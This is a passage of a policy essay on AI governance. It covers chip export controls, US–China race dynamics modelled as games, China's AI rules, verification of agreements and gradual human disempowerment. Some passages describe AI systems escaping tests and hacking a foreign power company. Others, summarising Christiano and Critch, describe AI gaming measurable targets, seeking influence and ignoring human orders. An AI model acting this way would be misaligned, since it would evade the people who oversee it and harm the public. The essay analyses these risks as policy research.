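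A more worrying result for AI comes from Babiker (2005), *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, which modelled energy-intensive industries in which a few large firms have economies of scale and can relocate. Under some assumptions, leakage reached 130%, so the policy increased total emissions. Frontier AI also has a few large firms with huge fixed costs, and they can deliver their product over the internet, while cement is expensive to ship. But AI developers depend heavily on Nvidia for chips, while cement makers can buy kilns from many suppliers. The 14% average is therefore a weak guide to AI, where leakage depends largely on whether governments control the chips.

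### Following the customer, the chip and the company

A state can make safety a condition of selling in its market, as the European Union does. This rule removes most of the benefit of serving that market from abroad, but it has little effect on a company that does not need those customers or keeps its model for internal use.

A state can also regulate how chips are used abroad. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, it needs a licence for chips it already has. Existing providers have 90 days,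 until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

The set amount is low, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply. Companies also cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work between connected sites, because the rule counts together data centres that operate as a single pool, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out.

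The rule makes private companies do much of the checking. A chip supplier must find out how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a violation. However, a data centre can check who signs a contract more easily than who ultimately uses the results. An earlier rule depends even more on the customer's honesty. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes how Chinese buyers of certain chips must themselves prevent banned users from accessing the chips remotely.

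The new rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill to extend its authority to such services, but Congress has not passed it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The rule also covers only foreign data centres. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that BIS has limited tools to restrict remote use of chips located in the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. It suggested that Washington may have deliberately left cloud access open so that it could observe Chinese companies, keep their business and still be able to threaten to cut them off later. Governments also bargain over chip access, which makes restricting it a less dependable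 safety tool.

For an American safety law, the most important gap is the exemption for American companies. The new rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier files monthly reports. The chip controls would therefore not stop an American developer from moving its training to Malaysia to avoid a domestic limit. BIS would at least learn from the reports who received which chips, how many and where. Congress could close the gap by making the exemption depend on compliance with American safety rules.

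A simpler remedy is to apply the safety rule to the company instead of the site. The American ban on foreign bribery works this way, and so do the chip controls. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance that the licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate. If Congress limited what American companies may train anywhere in the world, they could not avoid the limit by renting servers in Abu Dhabi. A company could escape only by ceasing to be American, which would mean moving its control, and probably much of its staff, abroad.

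Ownership can be hard to establish, however. The Financial Times traced one supply chain to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. According to NDTV's summary of the investigation, a partly owned subsidiary in California escaped the ban, changed its name to Aivres and kept buying from Nvidia. A safety law would need to cover companies that a firm controls as well as those it majority-owns. Inspectors would also need access to sites abroad, which requires the host government's help or the company's consent. A rule that applies to American companies everywhere would still leave foreign rivals free to take their customers, as happened with bribery rules before 1997.

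None of these measures can recall published weights. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls On Export, Reexport And Transfer* (2025) notes that the Biden administration's rule on exporting model weights covered only closed models. BIS repealed the rule in November 2026 without having enforced it. A state can forbid its own companies to publish weights that are too dangerous, and should decide this before publication. But many of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's 2026 data come from Chinese companies, and China's government is best placed to stop them from publishing.

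## The United States and China

An American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wherever they train their models, but only the Chinese government can bind DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The two governments are therefore in the same position as the two firms in the opening example, except that nobody can fine them. Many American politicians expect that if the United States restrains its companies and China does not, the United States will lose a lead that they consider vital to national security.

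### What the lead is supposed to be worth

Two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump answered on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Asianet Newsable, he said the government already had great power over AI companies and warned that restrictions on AI and data centres would help China. Members of Congress had made similar claims at a Senate hearing in June. Senator Jim Banks said the leading nation would "set the terms of the world's economy" and have the military advantage (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

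Amodei shares much of this fear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei thinks Chinese developers might lose control of their models, and if they did not, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. But he draws a different conclusion from Trump's. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down at most by the length of their lead over authoritarian states. A longer lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown.

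This is why Amodei wants both to restrict China's access to chips and to slow American companies. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. In his November essay, Amodei backed three bills to tighten export controls, including one to track Nvidia chips abroad more closely. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that lawmakers were negotiating to add the bills to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

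Beijing rejects the controls and says countries should cooperate on AI instead of confronting each other. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality. Chinese ministries also objected to the November rule on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China would gain from an end to the controls, so its appeal for cooperation is partly self-interested. But it has a fair point about incentives, because the controls apply however carefully Chinese companies behave, and China cannot escape them by adopting safety rules.

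Other critics doubt that anybody has defined winning. Bauschard accepts that the United States must be able to defend itself, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A country could have the best model while its rival had more factories, robots and drones. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the answer in practice is always "further". If she is right, a slowdown that has to wait for a comfortable lead will never start. The government could partly solve this by stating in advance how it will test for a lead and how large a lead is enough.

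Pursuing a lead could also make China more dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and start an arms race. Bauschard adds that a large American lead might give China a reason to act before it loses the chance. In May Anthropic argued that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* said the company held its position dogmatically and was unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

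### How much of the lead a waiting period would use

Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If companies produce three generations of models a year, and each wait of 60 to 90 days under his proposed law delays all progress by its full length, the three waits would set companies back 180 to 270 days. Waits of 60 days would use up almost all of a six-month lead, and waits of 90 days would use up about three quarters of a twelve-month lead.

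This is an upper bound, and as an estimate of the first year's loss it is too high even on its own assumptions. A 60-day wait would lengthen each generation from four months to six, so companies would complete two generations in the year and lose 120 days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose about 155 days, not 270. The waits would still add up in later years if China never slowed down.

The wait would also let much progress continue because, as The Straits Times notes, it bars only the use of a new model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock therefore estimate that 60-day waits would cause a total delay of only 126 days.

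A slower American industry might slow China too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. They distill American models, buy training data once it gets cheaper, and copy methods that others have already tested. The article cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead. Distillation would account for most of the difference between the expected and actual leads.

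If half of any American delay also delayed China, a 126-day delay would shorten the American lead by only 63 days. The one-half figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the actual share. The share may be falling as American models become harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic has early evidence of a 90 to 99% drop in the data that copiers collect, although it expects them to find ways around this.

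Blocking the copying completely might extend the American lead from 7 months to 13. But a slowdown in the United States would then no longer slow China, so the full 126-day delay would come off the lead, leaving about 9 months. If copying continued and half the delay passed on to China, about 5 months would remain. On these figures, Amodei is right that protecting models from copying leaves more room for a slowdown.

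The lead may also be longer than it looks. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to the lead. All this suggests that the United States could adopt the waiting period without first reaching an agreement with China. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any estimate of the lead. If he is right, a domestic law is not enough and the two countries need an agreement.

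### Which game the two states are in

In the opening table, a party that races while the other restrains itself gets 4, and joint restraint gives each 3. A state that races alone gets the full 4 only if it stays in control of what it builds. Suppose each state would lose 20 if an AI system escaped control anywhere, and that one racing state has a 10% chance of causing this. The expected loss of 2 lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

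If Washington puts the danger at 1%, however, racing alone is worth 3.8 and Washington is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could therefore be playing different games even if they disagreed only about that probability. Beijing might prefer joint restraint but still race because it expects Washington to. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Xi Jinping says that AI must always remain under human control. Neither remark shows how likely either man thinks the danger is.

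Even a state that takes the danger seriously may race if its rival does. If only the rival races, the state gets 0 − 2 = −2. If the state races too and this adds no danger, it gets 1 − 2 = −1. But two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one. If together they have a 20% chance of disaster, each state gets 1 − 4 = −3 when both race, so a state does better to hold back even if its rival doesn't.

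In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the two states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Their premise is the belief that makes a race attractive, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the losing state has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes, the winner may lose control of such a powerful system, and whoever does control it could escape democratic limits at home. The argument is strong against people who hold that belief, but weaker against a government that expects AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage at little risk, because that government is in a prisoner's dilemma.

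Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the trade-off between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a rival, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

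Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore cut safety and overtake the leader if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.2 when enmity is complete (*e* = 1) and 0.5 when *e* is 0.4.

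In the model, a state can maintain more safety if its lead grows or if the two sides mind each other's success less. This makes the dispute over chip controls more precise. If the controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety level stays at 0.5. Less expectedly, the teams generally take more risk the more they know about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close cuts its safety in response. This is not an argument against inspecting compliance, because the model contains no agreement that the teams could check.

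*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already partly restrains states. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage takes the place of a fine, which nobody can impose on a state. If a rival would wreck the project half the time and leave the racing state with nothing, racing alone would be worth 2 on average instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from restraint.

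The threat of sabotage works only if states can see which projects to attack and believe their rivals would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about which actions would trigger which responses, openness about data centres, and building those centres far from cities. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so a state may hold back from sabotage even when it fears what a rival is building. An attack on a data centre could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

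| Account | Danger | Information | Use of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Too small to put off a lone racer | Makes no difference, since racing is always better | Useful only together with penalties or rewards |
| Assurance game, including Katzke and Futerman | Large enough that racing alone is worse than joint restraint | Each state has to judge whether the other will hold back | May be enough by itself |
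| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Grows as the winner cuts safety | Knowing rivals' capabilities generally adds danger | Not in the model |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's success threatens the others as much as its loss of control | States can find and reach each other's projects | Reduces mistaken attacks |

No one has good evidence for which of these accounts is right, because that depends mostly on what a few leaders believe. The assurance game is the most hopeful account that fits public statements from both governments, but a policy that relied on it would fail if either leader privately thought the danger was small.

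### The rules China already has

China has had binding rules on AI for longer than any American state has had a law on frontier models, though American arguments about the AI race often treat it as a country where AI companies can do as they like. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Rules on synthetic images, audio and video followed in January 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public chatbots could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

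For the assessment, a 2024 technical document calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of the state to discrimination and infringement of privacy. At least 90% of the answers in a hand-checked sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. No American law required chatbots to pass a comparable test before release.

China's new rules on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that the two companies, among the country's largest technology firms, were withdrawing products before the rules took effect. Chinese companies therefore give up business because of regulation too, in this case by withdrawing products that American competitors could still sell.

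But these rules mainly govern what the Chinese public sees. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. So a developer can train a model of any size, use it internally and have it help build a successor without passing the assessment. The rules set no computing threshold or waiting period, and would not stop a developer from publishing weights for people abroad to download. Government guidance from 2025 discusses loss of control but is not binding.

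China's government hardly needs a new law to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Beijing could probably restrain a frontier AI developer faster than Congress could. But foreigners would find that restraint harder to rely on, because officials could withdraw an informal instruction just as quickly.

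### The dialogue since September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, according to China Daily (2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune (2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

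It is unclear whether that exchange took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet.

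Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, China's Commerce Ministry announced that officials had held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government appears to have announced a similar meeting on AI by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have counted the summit itself as the exchange on AI.

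Bessent did report one result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA points out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It covers much more than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which was limited to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no text defines involvement, so even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could count as involved.

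The incident channel could be valuable even though it restrains nobody. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But a government can only warn about incidents it knows about, so the channel depends on domestic rules that require companies to report them.

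Trump has said that the two countries could work together on safeguards while insisting that "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the economist Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Amodei proposes something similar. Beijing has little reason to accept permanent inferiority in exchange for safety, so an agreement would probably have to include concessions to it on chips.

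### Burnham's proposed compact

Britain has tried to widen the talks. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that his country could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans always keep control of AI systems, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

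- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on reporting and outside checks could become legal duties fairly easily, but the one on control describes a result that nobody knows how to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, a compact meant to keep AI under control would have to say what companies must not build until better methods exist, and Burnham has not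 proposed such a limit.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot punish a member. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". At home, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. He would have a stronger case abroad if Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, had already made transparency and testing compulsory. The institute plans to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. These may be more useful than the compact because states can adopt them one at a time.

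### What inspectors would have to show

A state that slowed its AI companies would need to know within months whether its rival had done the same, so reviews as slow as those under the bribery convention would be of little use. Inspectors must establish different things depending on what the states have promised.

A limit on large training runs is the easiest to check. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and whether any large data centre is undeclared. Satellites can find buildings and power lines. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking chip inventories and fitting chips with features that report their location. Inspectors would also have to tell whether a declared data centre was training a new model or running an old one for customers.

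Inspectors would not have to find every hidden chip to enforce an agreement. In a hypothetical case where a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need 30 months, which gives inspectors a long time to find it. If steady progress in software doubled each chip's effective output every year, the secret run would take only about 17 months. An agreement would therefore have to tighten its limits on hidden chips as research advanced.

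A waiting period is much harder to verify. Inspectors would have to know when a model was finished, see records of its use and understand what the researchers were doing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access to a company, the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. That may work inside a company in San Francisco, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government giving Americans such access to Alibaba, or the US government letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic.

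Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They could inspect without learning much about how the missiles worked, because a missile is large and hard to disguise. Model weights are easier to hide because they fit on a few portable drives. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government speed up work on technology that would let mutually distrustful parties verify agreements about AI, which suggests that the technology is not ready.

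Openness also carries a military risk if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage, because a rival could use a list of data centres meant to reassure it to choose targets. Chip controls may also make verification harder. If Chinese developers switch from renting American chips through foreign clouds to using their own, Washington will have fewer records of what they do.

### Whether a domestic law makes an offer credible

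A president who offers to slow down American AI companies has to show that he can. The White House accord is voluntary, and as of 4 December 2026 the strongest federal proposals were still bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and MONITOR would also require approval before an advanced model is released. They say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Beijing cannot base an agreement on an informal practice that this president or the next could drop at any time.

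A statute would improve the offer because Chinese officials could read the law, an agency would have the power to carry it out, and American inspectors would already be collecting the records that a foreign government might ask to see. It would also show that the United States was willing to make sacrifices for safety. Lifland wants to go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", before trying very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

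China's response to an American law restraining AI companies would depend on which game the two countries are in. In an assurance game, the law gives China a reason to hold back too, because it makes the United States less likely to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, China gains by racing whatever the United States does, so the law gives it no reason to hold back, and the United States would have given away something it could have traded. After the United States banned foreign bribery, other rich countries took twenty years to agree to do the same, and American AI companies probably don't have a lead that long.

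Congress could reduce this risk by making part of the law conditional. The law might require a 30-day wait immediately and extend it to 90 days once China enforced a comparable rule that inspectors could check. The first 30 days would reduce the American lead only slightly, and the United States could offer the other 60 in exchange for China's rule. The condition should name only China, so that it does not become as empty as Britain's 1906 promise on white phosphorus matches.

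A law still cannot guarantee that a later government will enforce it, as the pause in new bribery cases showed. The problem is worse in China, where no independent court or opposition party could object if the leadership quietly told a company to carry on. Each side would therefore need to see what the other's developers were doing, regardless of the laws in place.

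## A regulator inside a gradual-disempowerment scenario

Suppose the United States and China both limited what their companies may train, and inspectors confirmed that the companies complied. Banks, hospitals, ministries and armies could still replace people with the AI models they already had. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen through the adoption of AI instead of its development. A regulator who wanted to prevent it would have to deal with thousands of organisations, most of which have never trained a model.

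### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The more important reason, the researchers think, is that these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. People rarely notice how much this protects them, because nobody has lived without it.

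Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI models do most of the work, wages shrink, and unless somebody redistributes the income, households lose their influence over what companies produce. GDP could keep growing while a growing share of it went to data centres and other things that AI systems use.

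Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. AI models could keep such a belief in circulation by writing about it, recommending it and discussing it, even if it harmed everyone who held it.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A police officer can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. The rulers of a rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they need little from other citizens.

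Competition drives the replacement, because companies and governments that keep people in charge become slower than their rivals. People also hasten the change by preparing for it. Students have little reason to spend years learning work that AI may soon do, so employers later find fewer trained people to hire. The early signs could be encouraging, because in a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

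*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that social systems can damage one another as well as correct one another. A healthy state may correct a failing economy, and voters may correct the state, but a company that profits from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising in favour of more replacement. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. If it restricts AI-generated media to protect culture, officials gain power over what people read.

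*Memetic Capture* (2026), which extends the argument, holds that the problem starts in culture, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. Its main evidence is the claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but it cites a 2014 source, which is too early to establish this. The order in which the systems fail probably matters less than whether failure spreads from one to another. On that question, Kulveit and colleagues offer historical parallels, such as the tobacco industry's influence on both law and public attitudes, but no measurements.

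### Who could have stopped it

Two older scenarios show the process from start to finish. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to do their jobs, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. For years they sell people cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they have done harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

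In one version, regulators respond by demanding detailed reports from the companies and their banks. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax theirs too or lose importance. By the time people ask officials to shut down the production web, doing so would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

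Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends toward the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to hold one member back. A company that alone refuses to automate is like the straggler, while a rule for all companies redirects the group. The story therefore supports collective decisions over individual restraint. However, countries in the story are also under pressure to keep up with each other, and Critch simply assumes that the strict ones give in. That is not a safe assumption for every rule, since Britain's cotton mills stayed in business with shorter hours than their Prussian rivals.

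Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, is less encouraging in *What failure looks like* (2019), because the people in his scenario may not know when to act. He expects AI to be much better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure than at giving them what they actually want. For example, a police force could use it to lower reported crime by discouraging complaints. For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to correct the failures too, and they judge its corrections by yet another measure. Meanwhile, many people do get richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some states slow down anyway and quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

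The second half of Christiano's essay adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Military leaders may issue an order and find that the automated institutions below them ignore it. He also warns that if regulators deal promptly with small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one that alarms the public into accepting expensive measures.

In Critch's story, governments acting together could have stopped the process early. They could still stop it late, but doing so would mean a civil war. In Christiano's story, a large state could have slowed things down at home, but it had no clear signal of when to do so, and by the end nobody could slow them down. Christiano concedes that any precise version of such a catastrophe is very unlikely. Neither story includes a government that prepared in advance.

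### Replies to the 2025 paper

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from August 2025, disputes that everyone would lose power. If AI models earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the models do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders should be able to coordinate, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. The writer guesses that, if developers solve technical alignment, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

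This is a good reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it shouldn't reassure most people. If a few officials and AI owners ran the state, they could still have chosen otherwise, but the public could no longer remove them. Owning capital may also protect the owners less than the notes assume. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

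In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett drew a different lesson from the aristocracy's decline. Few people think that decline was bad, so he asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could also be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and most of the population gained a say. A transfer of power to AI systems would be comparable only if those systems had interests that mattered morally and people kept the protection of the law.

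*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the 2025 paper describes feedback that worsens disempowerment but ignores feedback that would slow it. People threatened by machines have often organised, from the Luddites who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in America, Europe and China because their institutions differ. Both points are fair, and a regulator is one form of resistance. But the screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts. Strikes become weaker as AI replaces the strikers, so this kind of resistance works best early on.

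### The same story with a capable regulator

The scenario now includes a regulator with honest staff, good data and legal power over every firm and agency that uses AI. In this invented example, the state collects 100 in revenue at each stage, and a strict rule on replacing people with AI would cost it a third of the taxes that AI firms pay. The table applies the four tests for a locus of decision.

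| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from workers | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| Revenue from AI firms | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Revenue lost through the rule | 3 | 17 | 30 |
| Available alternative | Yes | Yes, though officials need AI advice to design it | On paper, if institutions still obey |
| Knowledge in time | Weak | Good, if officials can check it themselves | Officials know mostly what AI tells them |
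| Ability to sustain the choice | Strong | Doubtful alone, better with other states | Very weak |
| Effect on the outcome | Large | Moderate | Small |

Early on, the state depends on workers' taxes and politicians need workers' votes. The rule costs little, and experienced people are still available to do the work it reserves for them. But the regulator has trouble proving that the rule is needed, because its only evidence is a forecast, and wages may even be rising. A factory inspector could at least point to an injured child.

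By the middle stage, the regulator can see that labour's share of income has fallen and that ministries have stopped training junior staff. But the rule has become five times as expensive, and AI firms supply much of the advice on what it would cost. Many voters now live on payments funded by AI taxes, so they may oppose it too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which officials focus on visible emergencies, such as collapsing industries, and neglect the slow loss of influence. Elections continue, but representatives merely "ratify algorithmic recommendations".

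In the late stage, officials cannot collect taxes or run hospitals without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again, and essential services to depend so heavily on AI that removing it could make them collapse. The regulator may still have every legal power it started with, but to use those powers it would need years to retrain people and would have to rely on automated agencies to carry out the plan.

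The regulator learns more as it loses the ability to act. David Collingridge described this pattern for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It weakens the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can wait and respond to problems as they emerge, because by then they may no longer have the means.

Legislators could reduce the problem by passing a law early that takes effect only if a measurable condition is met. A tax on AI use, for instance, might begin if labour's share of national income fell from around 60% to below 50%. If the share never fell that far, the law would impose almost no burden. A later legislature could repeal it, but would have to do so publicly, just as the decline that the law anticipated was happening.

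*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. On that definition, one thing the regulator should protect is people's means of regaining influence. An inspector can check whether an agency still has the trained staff, written procedures and legal authority to take a task back from AI, while "human control" is too vague to check.

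### What a rule on adoption would name

A limit on frontier training applies to a few companies and to an event that an inspector can identify, but AI adoption has no such event. Suppose that each of 1,000 firms can gain 5 units by replacing its managers with AI, and that each replacement reduces human influence, which does 8 units of harm spread evenly over all the firms. If every firm does it, each gains 5 and loses 8. But a firm that holds back gives up 5 and avoids only 0.008 of harm to itself. Each firm can truthfully say that its own replacement does almost no harm to any one firm, and the regulator cannot identify which firm's replacement went too far.

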